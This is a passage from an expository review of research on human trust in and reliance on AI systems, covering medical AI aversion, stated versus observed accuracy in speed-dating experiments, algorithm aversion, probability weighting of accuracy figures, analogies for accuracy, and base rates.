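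As in the juries, people leaned more towards accuracy in medicine. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were almost twice as high there as in hiring or credit scoring, and about 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. But the gap between medicine and the other settings was much smaller than in the juries. The study's statistical model implies that about 41% of people who saw error rates and did not have to justify their decision would choose the 95% system for the eye disease, and about 27% would for hiring. Setting, wording and accountability together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. Personality had a clearer influence. People who tended to trust AI systems preferred accuracy, while those who liked exploring technology preferred transparency.

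Opinion was more divided than among the jurors, which isn't surprising, since the participants took about seven minutes on the whole questionnaire and an eye disease is less urgent than a stroke. Hunsicker and colleagues also described the same performance as either an accuracy rate or an error rate. People who read accuracy rates reported slightly more trust in the system they had picked, but the wording had no significant effect on which system they picked.

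Across these studies, people prefer accuracy to explanations most strongly when mistakes have serious consequences, when there is a clear right answer, and when the person affected can do little with an explanation. None of the results supports the idea that people care only about accuracy. The strength of the preference varies so much with the options and the setting that saying "the public prefers accuracy" means little without describing both.

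### A human or a machine

Patients may also have to choose between a system and a person. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines algorithm aversion as preferring human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. It also describes a softer form, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence of who does better. This preference is not obviously a mistake, so experiments have to tell participants how well the humans and the algorithms perform.

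*Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) compared responses to human and AI providers in a series of experiments on screening, diagnosis and treatment. When the two performed equally well, people were less likely to use the AI, and they would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way round. In a choice task like the Danish one, participants chose between providers that differed in type, price and accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%). Whether the provider was human influenced choices most, accuracy slightly less, and price much less. The accuracy range was again narrow, at only six percentage points.

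Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the experiments and showed that participants preferred a medical AI to a human provider when the AI was more accurate. Participants had rated their preference between two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider, which in some conditions was an AI. When the AI was as accurate as the human, they preferred the human. When it was slightly more accurate, the average rating was between 4.64 and 5.25, depending on the kind of care, and when it was much more accurate, between 5.48 and 5.97. Accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether the provider was human.

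In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and colleagues (2020) agreed that a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh the reluctance, and said they had never claimed otherwise. The original finding still holds in a more limited form, in that participants favoured a superior AI less strongly than they favoured an equally superior human. In their rejoinder, Pezzo and Beckstead warn that researchers who cite the experiments may overlook that better results can overcome the reluctance.

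Longoni and Bonezzi attribute much of the handicap to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is special about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant. The reluctance disappeared when the care was described as personalised, when it was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. The worry is reasonable for a patient who is unlike the people in the test. But it applies equally to a doctor's success rate, and participants seem to have assumed a doctor would notice the difference.

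People may also overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge) reports five experiments with 2,699 participants and attributes resistance to medical AI partly to the sense that algorithms are a black box and partly to an illusion of understanding how human doctors decide. If so, some people who choose a doctor because they want to understand the decision are giving up accuracy without gaining that understanding.

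The reluctance also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as choosing whom to date, than for tasks that seem objective. The evidence comes from four online experiments with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. *Let the Machine Decide*, their summary for managers, recommends giving people empirical evidence that an algorithm outperforms humans to increase its use. This agrees with the medical experiments, in which better figures shifted preferences towards the AI.

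Some effective ways of building trust, however, provide no evidence about the algorithm itself. Boston University's summary of *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a test of two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. More people clicked on the one that mentioned studies showing that "objective, quantifiable data" are the best way to choose a partner. This result is more informative than a rating because clicks are real behaviour. But the advertisement gave no information about how often this algorithm was right, so any trust it created was unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

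### What people ask before accepting a figure

In most of these experiments, participants chose between descriptions of systems, and almost none received an answer from a system, saw one fail or suffered from its mistakes. A juror who votes for System C, for example, has not yet accepted its diagnosis of their own stroke. Such a vote is closer to a statement of trust than to an act of reliance, and the weak correlations that Patton collected suggest that stated trust is a poor predictor of reliance. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they measured attitudes, not choices with consequences. Other experiments have tested how people behave once they have a system's answers in front of them.

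The researchers also asked participants to take the performance figures as true, because people cannot weigh accuracy against explanations while doubting that the accuracy is real. But the juries' organisers had picked the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, rather than taking them from real systems. A patient or hospital told that a system is "95% accurate" first has to decide whether to believe it. The choice experiments leave out this step, which may be when people most want to know more about the system.

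*Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 18 patients, 14 physicians and six nurse coordinators about a program that would predict how long people with advanced heart failure would survive after receiving an implanted pump. The program was still in early development, so the answers were hypothetical, but the interviewees could name their own criteria for trusting it instead of choosing from a list.

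Both physicians and patients talked mostly about accuracy. Some physicians were content with about 70%, while others demanded 90% or more. Some were referring to a statistic that measures how well a program ranks patients by risk, rather than the share of correct answers, so a physician who asks for "0.9" might not be satisfied by a program that is right 90% of the time. Several physicians wanted stricter standards for a life-or-death decision about the implant than for managing care afterwards.

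Physicians and patients also questioned the evidence behind the number. Physicians wanted to know whether the patients in the data had received the same model of pump and whether the program accounted for differences between surgical teams. One pointed out that the available records covered only patients already selected for the implant, so they could not show what would happen to people who did not get one. Some patients doubted that any program could account for their determination to follow medical advice, or for an accident that tore out the pump's cable.

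Hardly anyone asked to understand the calculations. One physician said, "For me, the black box issue is not a huge issue". Kostick-Quenet and colleagues therefore distinguish between explaining a program's sources, meaning the data it learned from, and explaining its functioning. Their interviewees mainly wanted the sources explained. Many also wanted to know which factors had most influenced a prediction, especially physicians facing a prediction that contradicted their own judgement. This makes trust based on evidence harder to separate from trust based on understanding. Someone who asks where the data came from wants to understand the test and its relevance to the patient, rather than the program's reasoning.

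Interviews about other systems suggest that many patients would leave these questions to someone else. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* traces patients' trust in the AI to good experiences with doctors and hospitals. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 14 of 20 patients and 10 of 11 health professionals named proven performance as a condition for trusting a program that helps rule out heart disease. But eight of the patients also said they would trust the program as long as their doctor did, and five of the professionals wanted to know that their colleagues trusted and used it. If a patient relies on a doctor who relies on colleagues, the patient is protected only if one of them has looked at the program's test results.

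## How stated accuracy and first-hand experience change trust

A loan officer who starts using an AI system may know only that it was right in 90% of its tests. After a few years, the officer also knows which borrowers repaid, and the system's accuracy in that office may be above or below 90%. The test figure may or may not still affect how much the officer trusts the system. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) separated the effects of stated and observed accuracy in three experiments, and later researchers have borrowed its design.

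### Forty speed dates

In the first experiment, 1,994 online workers in the US predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read a description of one dater, a few facts about the other, and the first dater's ratings of how attractive, sincere or intelligent the other had seemed. They guessed whether the first dater wanted to meet the other again, saw a machine-learning model's guess, and then gave a final answer. The task needs no special training, and the daters had recorded the right answers.

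Yin and colleagues randomly divided the participants into groups. Some learned nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large set of speed-dating data, and saw this figure again beside every prediction. The figures were real, since the researchers had built four models that reached these accuracies on 500 held-out cases. But all four models gave the same predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, so the groups differed only in what they were told about accuracy.

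After 20 dates, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. They did not learn which answers had been right. Then they worked through the other 20 dates. About half of the participants earned ten cents for each correct answer on top of a flat $1.50.

Before the feedback, people who had read a high accuracy figure followed the model more often. Almost all the significant differences were between people who had read 90% or 95% and people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. Reading 70% apparently made people little more likely to follow the model than reading no figure, and an experiment on loan decisions likewise found no effect from stating an accuracy of 75%. People who are told nothing about a model's accuracy seem to treat it much like a model with a mediocre score.

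Yin and colleagues measured the size of these effects with eta squared, the share of the variation between people that their group accounts for:

η² = variation between the group averages ÷ total variation between people

It would be 1 if everyone in a group behaved identically and only the groups differed, and 0 if all the groups had the same average. The stated figure had these effects before and after the feedback:

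| | η² before feedback | η² after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

The stated accuracy therefore accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback, and for 1.4% afterwards. A group's average was typically about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall average before the feedback, and about an eighth after it. Even the larger effect is modest, because most of the variation was between people who had read the same accuracy figure.

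In this experiment, experience weakened the effect of the stated accuracy but did not eliminate it, although some later papers say it did. After the feedback, people who had read 90% or 95% still switched more than people who had read 60%, and the overall effect was still clearly significant. However, people who had read 70% no longer differed significantly from those who had read the higher figures.

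The ten-cent bonus had no detectable effect on reliance or reported trust. As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, this result may not hold when the stakes are much higher, as they are for someone with a suspicious mole.

### How much should twenty cases count?

Whether people were right to discount the stated figure depends on how similar the dates in the experiment were to those in the original test. If they were alike, someone who had read 90% could add the model's 16 correct predictions out of 20 in the experiment to its 450 out of 500 in the test, for a total of 466 out of 520, or 89.6%. For someone who had read 60%, the total would be 316 out of 520, or 60.8%. Their trust in the model should therefore have differed almost as much after the feedback as before.

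A score of 16 out of 20 is also weak evidence by itself. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, and a model that is right 70% of the time will get 16 or more right about 24% of the time. Yin and colleagues warn that people may come to distrust an accurate model because it did badly on the first few tasks they saw.

But participants could not check that the dates were alike, and all they knew about the test set was that it was "large". A user whose cases differ from the test cases has good reason to give more weight to a few results of their own. Yin and colleagues accept this, and think it is good for people to learn from experience where the test does not reflect real use. The experiment cannot show whether participants reasoned this way or simply found a recent score more vivid than an old one.

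### When experience contradicts the figure

In the first experiment, the model always scored 80%, not far from any of the stated figures. The second experiment used more extreme scores. Its 757 participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, then learned that it had scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 dates. When the model had scored 100%, people who had read 90% still followed it more than people who had read 60%. When it had scored 55%, the stated figure no longer had a significant effect.

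The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, tested the effect of observed accuracy directly. The model scored 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 dates, then gave everyone the same advice on the last 20. People followed this advice more often if the model had done better earlier, regardless of whether they had read that it was 50% or 90% accurate. The stated accuracy still had an effect, this time even among people who had seen the model score 55%.

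| Observed accuracy | Stated figures compared | Did the stated figure still affect reliance after feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (experiment 1) | None, 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% | Yes, but less than before |
| 100% (experiment 2) | 60% and 90% | Yes |
| 55% (experiment 2) | 60% and 90% | No significant effect |
| 55%, 80% or 100% (experiment 3) | 50% and 90% | Yes, at all three levels |

The two results at 55% seem to conflict. Yin and colleagues suggest that they differ because the stated figures were 30 percentage points apart in the second experiment and 40 in the third, and a larger gap makes a small remaining effect easier to detect. Sample size is not the reason, since the number of people per group was similar. If so, the stated figure probably still had an effect in the second experiment, but one too small for a study of that size to detect.

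The accuracy of the model's later advice also differed between the experiments. In the second, a model that had scored 55% was right on only 55% of the remaining dates, while in the third, the model was right on 80% whatever its earlier score. Participants in the second experiment may have received more advice that looked implausible, which could have made the stated figure matter less. The experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations.

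In either case, it was reasonable for people to give the stated figure less weight here. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so people who had read 90% had strong reason to suspect the figure did not apply to these dates. The result did not give people who had read 60% the same reason for doubt, because a model that is right 60% of the time would do this badly about 40% of the time.

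The pattern also seems to hold when users have more information about the system. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated and observed accuracy both generally affected trust and reliance more than the model's confidence scores did, especially after people had gained experience.

### Comparing the model with oneself

In all ten groups of the first experiment, people's final answers agreed with the model more often after the feedback than before. This included the groups who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%, who might have been expected to trust it less. Yin and colleagues therefore looked at what people might be comparing the observed score with.

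Participants probably compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 did at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates, so the feedback screen showed almost everyone that the model was the better forecaster. People might also have compared their own score with the stated figure. To test this, Yin and colleagues looked at 176 participants who scored between the stated figure and the model's actual score. For example, someone might have read that the model was 60% accurate, scored 70%, and then seen that the model had scored 80%. If these participants had compared themselves with the stated figure, they should have relied on the model less. Instead, those who had read 60% switched to its answer more often than before, by 15 percentage points without the bonus and 11 with it.

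Yin and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Every participant saw the feedback screen, so there was no comparison group for measuring how much reliance would have risen without it, through practice or tiredness. The stated accuracy also seems to have had some effect. The rise in switching was not significant in three of the four groups that had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate. In the second experiment, people who had read 90% did not clearly come to rely on the model more after seeing it score 55%, even though they had scored lower themselves.

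Still, if people do compare the model's accuracy with their own, that is the right comparison for anyone who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, even if the model has fallen short of its stated accuracy. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend that people first try the task on their own and see how they did, because otherwise they have to guess how accurate they are.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

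People who saw a summary score mostly came to rely on the model more, but people who watch an algorithm make its mistakes one at a time may come to rely on it less. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In three studies, participants played admissions officers and used information such as test scores and work experience to predict how real business students had ranked among their classmates. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers.

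Four of the studies varied what participants saw first. One group made practice forecasts and saw their own errors, a second saw a statistical model's errors, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. In the remaining study, everyone saw both. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, which in most of the studies meant their own.

The model was the better choice in every study. The human forecasters' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. Even they bet on it less often than people who had not seen its results, though the difference was not significant in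 one of the four studies that allowed this comparison. Seeing a human's larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

It would be natural to describe these people as having lost trust in a good system without cause, but their estimates of its accuracy had in fact improved. In the first study, a forecast earned a dollar if it fell within five percentiles of the student's true rank. Participants estimated how often the model's forecasts and their own would do so, and the average earnings show how often they really did:

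| | Estimate by people who had seen no results | Estimate by people who had seen both sets of results | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| Participant's own forecasts | 37% | 32% | 14% |

People greatly overestimated the model's accuracy at first, but their estimates became more accurate with experience. Expectations were just as unrealistic in the larger of the two airline studies, where people who had seen no results thought the model would place about 30 of the 50 states exactly, when its actual rate was equivalent to six.

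Their choices got worse because they corrected their view of the model more than their view of themselves. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.63 among those who had seen both sets. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 and 2.66 in the same two groups. Across the five studies, most people who were more confident in the model chose it, but most who were equally confident in both chose the human. If users keep overrating themselves, their trust in a system can become better calibrated while their decisions about when to rely on it get worse.

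*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that the aversion may come from a desire for perfect predictions and a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes. The 2015 data fit the second explanation better. In the larger airline study, people in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, so they did not choose their own forecasts for a better chance of perfection. But participants across the studies thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may expect a person to learn from an error but the model to keep making it.

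People sometimes trust algorithms more than humans at first. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Logg and colleagues in which people trusted predictions, including predictions of romantic matches, more when they believed the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. The preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's prediction and their own. In most of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in the human.

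*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses the term "algorithm aversion" differently, to mean any rejection of correct advice in rounds easy enough for people to see the right answer themselves. The rate was 45.1% among the general public and 44.4% at West Point, the US military academy. These figures show that under-reliance is common, but not that people had lost trust after seeing mistakes.

### Why experience can raise or lower reliance

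Several differences between the experiments could explain why experience increased reliance on the speed-dating model and reduced it on the forecasting model. The speed-dating participants saw two totals side by side, and the model's was nearly always higher. The admissions officers saw the model miss by 23 percentiles on average, while their own forecasts missed by 27. Few people would notice a four-point difference over 15 cases, but it would be obvious that the model was often far off. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the aversion also appeared in the airline studies, where the model's errors were only about half as large as people's own.

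The choice also differed between the studies. The speed-dating participants answered first and then decided on each date whether to follow the model, while the admissions participants committed to either the model or a human for all ten forecasts that counted. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Deciding case by case may reassure people in the same way.

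Expectations probably also matter. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs about an AI system, cites work arguing that trust depends on users' expectations as well as the system's results. It also cites a finding by Kocielnik and colleagues that people's willingness to accept an imperfect system depends on how designers frame the errors they should expect. Dietvorst and colleagues described their model as sophisticated but gave no accuracy figure, and participants assumed it was far better than it was. A figure that prepared them for regular mistakes might have reduced their disappointment, but the studies did not test this.

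Letting people correct a system can also reduce their trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked participants to check a simulated program that drew boxes around objects in images. People who adjusted the boxes thought the program less accurate, and trusted it less, than people who only marked its answers as right or wrong. Believing the program was learning from their corrections made no significant difference.

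This seems to contradict the finding that people like to modify an algorithm. One possible reason is that adjusting a forecast adds a person's own judgement, while redrawing a misplaced box corrects a mistake. Honeycutt and colleagues' later experiments partly support this. Participants adjusted the list of words that best indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, and doing so did not lower their trust.

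The same experiments suggest that people are poor at tracking a system's accuracy without a tally. Participants in every group thought the program became less accurate during the image task and more accurate during the text task, although its accuracy stayed the same in both. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, participants saw "observed accuracy" as a number on a screen, so the results show how people respond to a correct summary of their experience and are weaker evidence of what they would conclude from memory alone.

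### Judging a system without the right answers

Many users never see a summary of a system's accuracy or learn which of its answers were right. A college that uses a system to select applicants waits years to see how the admitted students do, and never learns how the rejected ones would have done. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) suspected that people in this position judge a system by whether it agrees with them, especially on questions where they feel sure of the answer.

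They tested this with 301 people and another set of speed dates. A pilot study had identified dates on which most people gave the same answer and felt confident, though not always correctly. Lu and Yin chose 20 of these, on which the majority was right 14 times and wrong six times. Participants received advice from one of three models. Each model was also right on 14 of the 20 dates, but the three differed in how often they agreed with the majority:

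| Model | Agrees with the majority | Right where the majority is right | Right where the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 of 20 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Medium agreement | 14 of 20 | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 |
| Low agreement | 8 of 20 | 8 of 14 | 6 of 6 |

Participants received no feedback. They all then saw the same advice on ten more dates that people generally found hard to predict. Those who had used the high-agreement model switched to its answer more often than those who had used the low-agreement one, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought their model was more accurate, competent and reliable, although it had been right exactly as often as the others.

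On the first 20 dates, however, the high-agreement model could not have corrected any of a typical participant's six mistakes, because it was wrong on exactly the same dates. The low-agreement model was right on those six dates but wrong on six others that the participant had right. Following it blindly would not have helped either, but a model can improve its users' answers only if it sometimes disagrees with them.

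Agreement is a reasonable cue when people are usually right about the questions they feel sure of, because a system that contradicts them on those questions is probably wrong. When people are confidently mistaken, the cue leads them to over-rely on systems that share their biases. The effect also carried over to the later dates, whether or not the model's advice on them was correct.

A single accuracy score changed this behaviour. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 dates that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People then followed the more accurate model more often, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. People who saw a score of 80% still rated the model as more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them, but they did not switch to its answer more often. Lu and Yin suggest that people who have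 often disagreed with a model may begin to doubt their own judgement when they learn that it was right 80% of the time.

In a third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model, again without feedback. People relied on the model less after disagreeing with it on dates they felt sure about, but only if they also felt sure about the dates where they agreed with it. If they had mostly felt unsure when they agreed, confident disagreements made no significant difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they know little about a task may not be alarmed enough when a system contradicts something they do know. The result is tentative because they had to exclude 94 of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

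### Fifteen moles and no diagnosis

In their skin-lesion study, Ventura and colleagues gave 418 participants one of five introductions to an AI system. One had no example predictions. The other four showed two predictions made with high confidence, two made with low confidence, one of each, or one of each plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the system's answer. Each participant also saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the system did better on some sets than on others.

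Ventura and colleagues expected trust to become better calibrated as people worked through the cases, but found no evidence that it did. This is a weak test of learning from experience, because participants saw 15 answers without learning which ones were wrong. The statistical models for tracking calibration from case to case also did not give reliable estimates, so the study has no direct measurement of how calibration changed.

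People can learn a system's accuracy when they get feedback. Yin and colleagues describe experiments by Yu and colleagues in which people worked with a system that looked for faulty items on an imaginary production line. Afterwards, the people found out how the system had performed. Their trust settled at a level that matched the system's accuracy, although failures affected trust more than successes did.

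Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw influenced them more than the introduction did. The strength of the evidence for this depends on the measure:

| | Variation explained by the set of cases | Further variation explained by the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in individual answers | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Calibration of that trust | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| General trust in the system | 0.2% | 2.4% |
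| Calibration of general trust | 12.4% | 1.5% |

The calibration scores overstate the importance of the cases. Each score measures the gap between a person's trust and the system's performance, and most scores used its performance on the cases that person saw. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70 out of 100, whatever they see. People who saw the system get 70% of their cases right would have a calibration error of 0, and people who saw it get 50% right would have an error of 20. The set of cases would explain all of the variation in calibration even though it hadn't affected anyone's trust.

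The raw ratings avoid this problem. The cases and the introduction mattered about equally for trust in individual answers. The cases explained almost none of the variation in general trust in the system, and the introduction did not explain a statistically significant amount either.

Participants whose introduction revealed the system's sensitivity to small distortions rated their trust in individual answers about six points higher, on a 100-point scale, than participants who had seen no examples, so the introduction did not make them more cautious. The modest effect of the cases must have come from what participants could see on the screen, such as a low score for resemblance to the training images, because they could not know which answers were wrong.

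## How people read an accuracy figure

Someone who reads that the mole app is right 90% of the time may remember the number correctly and still act as if it were lower. When people choose between gambles, they tend to give likely outcomes less weight than the probabilities warrant, and unlikely outcomes more. In 2026, Kamada, Wang and Yuizono used this tendency to study how people respond to a stated accuracy. They worked with a formula that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1992:

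W(p) = p^g / [p^g + (1 − p)^g]^(1/g)

Here p is the probability a person reads, W(p) is the weight they give it in their decision, and g is a number researchers estimate from people's choices. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The further g falls below 1, the less people distinguish between middling probabilities.

Kamada and colleagues estimated g at 0.751. For an accuracy of 90%, 0.9^0.751 is 0.924 and 0.1^0.751 is 0.177, which add up to 1.101. Raising this sum to the power of 1/0.751 gives 1.137, and 0.924 ÷ 1.137 is 0.81. The person acts roughly like someone who had read 81% and taken it at face value. Other percentages work out as follows:

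| Percentage a person reads | Weight in their decision |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 75% | 66% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 96% |

People give more weight to an improvement in accuracy near 100% than to a similar one in the middle of the range. Going from 60% to 70% prevents ten mistakes in a hundred and adds 8 points to the weight people give the figure, while going from 90% to 99% prevents nine mistakes and adds 15 points.

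These weights are rough. The estimate comes from 91 people online and 20 graduate students who considered hypothetical investments. Tversky and Kahneman estimated g at 0.61 for gambles with gains, which would give 90% a weight of only 71%. A low weight also does not show that people misunderstand the percentage, since they may turn down a good bet because they dislike risk or doubt the figure.

The distortion matters more when one of the options is certain. An investor compares an uncertain gain with keeping the money, so underweighting a 90% chance can change the decision. A user choosing between a system's answer and their own is comparing two uncertain options. Because W(p) always rises with p, a user who weights both chances in the same way will still prefer the more accurate source. So if people reject advice from a system that is right more often than they are, underweighting its percentage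 can't be the whole reason.

### "80% correct" or "20% incorrect"

A developer can describe the same system as 80% correct or 20% incorrect, but the formula treats the two descriptions differently. It gives "80% correct" a weight of 71%. It gives "20% incorrect" a weight of 25%, which leaves 75% for right answers. By this arithmetic, the system would look slightly better if the developer stated its error rate instead of its accuracy.

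Few advertisers would expect that, if only because the word "incorrect" makes people think about failure, whatever number comes with it. The formula leaves out this effect. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rates earned only slightly more trust than error rates, so the two tendencies may partly cancel out. They also matter less for very accurate systems. The formula gives right answers a weight of about 96% or 97% whether the system is described as "99% correct" or "1% incorrect".

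### Explaining 75% with trains, vaccines and weather forecasts

People may also follow good advice too rarely because a bare percentage means little to them. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this with 281 people who judged ten loan applications, each listing twelve details such as income and credit history. Participants made a decision before and after seeing an AI system's recommendation, and earned a bonus of ten pence for every right answer.

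One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also read that the system was 75% accurate. The third read the same figure and an analogy comparing the system's reliability to the punctuality of French trains, the accuracy of five-day weather forecasts or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid.

Earlier research gave some reason to expect analogies to help. He and colleagues cite research by Galesic and colleagues in which familiar comparisons, such as "as a car alarm is to theft", improved people's answers to medical problems. Less familiar comparisons had worked badly. When Barilli and colleagues compared health risks to drawing a red ball from a jar, people rated both a 1-in-100 risk and a 1-in-900 risk as lower than before, but got no better at telling them apart.

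In the loan experiment, neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people agreed with the system, how often they switched to its answer, or how they rated their trust in it. The only significant difference was that people who read an analogy made worse decisions. They were right 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who read only the figure and 54% for those who read neither.

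The participants' comments suggest that an analogy makes an accuracy figure clearer only if the reader knows how reliable the other thing is. One participant complained, "I've never experienced the punctuality of a French train". Another thought weather forecasts were wrong most of the time and found it ironic to compare them to a system that was 75% accurate. Of the 102 people who read an analogy, 57 commented on it negatively and 32 positively. Fourteen of the critics said the percentage alone was enough.

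He and colleagues then ran a second study to check whether badly chosen analogies were to blame. All 248 participants saw the three analogies, each with its own set of four loan applications. On a six-point scale, participants' familiarity averaged 1.7 with the French trains and 5.1 with the weather forecast, yet they relied on the system about equally with both, so the unfamiliar analogy was apparently no worse. But because everyone read analogies, the study could not show whether analogies in general lower people's accuracy.

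### Why the figure made no difference

Across all three groups of the first study, participants were right 52% of the time. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so anyone who had always followed it would have scored 70%. About half of people's mistakes came from accepting wrong advice and half from rejecting correct advice, or roughly 2.4 of each per person. Compared with always following the system, the average participant therefore lost 2.4 right answers by rejecting correct advice and gained only 0.6 by rejecting wrong advice:

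7 − 2.4 + 0.6 = 5.2 right answers out of ten

This was slightly worse than rejecting three recommendations at random, which would have lost 2.1 right answers and gained 0.9 on average, for a score of 5.8.

He and colleagues conclude that people understood the figure well enough but overestimated their own skill. If people had failed to understand the percentage, those who are good with numbers should have used it better, but participants' self-rated numeracy was not significantly related to their reliance. The formula from the investment study also fits this conclusion. It gives 75% a weight of 66%, still well above what people achieved alone. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice were right only 43% of the time, worse than tossing a coin.

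Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment adds some support, because people relied on the model more after seeing that it had outscored them. The loan participants never saw a score. Their two practice cases were the ones that a statistical model had classified correctly with the most confidence. These were probably among the easiest, so participants could easily have thought they were good at the task.

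However, the study did not ask participants how accurate they thought they were, so their overconfidence is an inference. Any overconfidence may also have been specific to these cases. The researchers chose some of the ten because the statistical model had got them wrong, and such cases may well be hard for people too. Pilot participants were right on 68% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. Someone who would do reasonably well on ordinary loan applications had no way of knowing that this set was harder.

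Overconfidence is a weaker explanation for the lower accuracy in the analogy group. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies reminded people that the system could be wrong, which made relying on it seem riskier than trusting themselves. Some participants' comments fit this idea. One wrote that even weather experts can't always be certain, and that this had helped them decide how far to follow the system. But if so, people should have followed the system noticeably less, and measured reliance did not drop significantly. They may have followed it about as often but in worse-chosen cases, though no one has explained why an analogy would cause that.

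### Was 75% too low?

In the speed-dating experiment, only figures of 90% or more clearly increased reliance. He and colleagues avoided such high figures because following a system that is almost always right would hardly have tested participants' judgement. They acknowledge that this may be why they found no effect.

An accuracy figure changes behaviour only if it differs from what people already assume. If participants who were given no accuracy information assumed the system was right about three times in four, then the others learned nothing new from reading "75%" or an analogy explaining it. In that case, the experiment would not show whether people understand accuracy figures or ignore them. Researchers could check this assumption by asking participants who were given no accuracy information to guess the system's accuracy.

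The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. He and colleagues recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting a moderate effect (an eta squared of about 0.06). The strongest effect in the first speed-dating experiment was that large, but the accuracy figures there ranged up to 95%. Reading a figure of 75% instead of no figure would probably have a smaller effect.

The results suggest that a mediocre accuracy figure, even when explained, won't persuade people to follow a system that is better than they are. They do not show that accuracy figures are useless. Showing people their own overall score, as in the speed-dating experiment, may work better, though He and colleagues note that earlier research found little benefit from feedback on single loan decisions.

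### When the condition is rare

The loan participants could apply the 75% accuracy figure to both kinds of advice because the cases were evenly split between applications to accept and applications to reject. But when a condition is rare, even someone who believes an accuracy figure can badly misjudge how likely a particular answer is to be right.

Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 1% of them have. The test has a sensitivity of 95%, so it catches 95 of the 100 people who are ill. Its specificity is also 95%, so it clears 9,405 of the 9,900 who are healthy.

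| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

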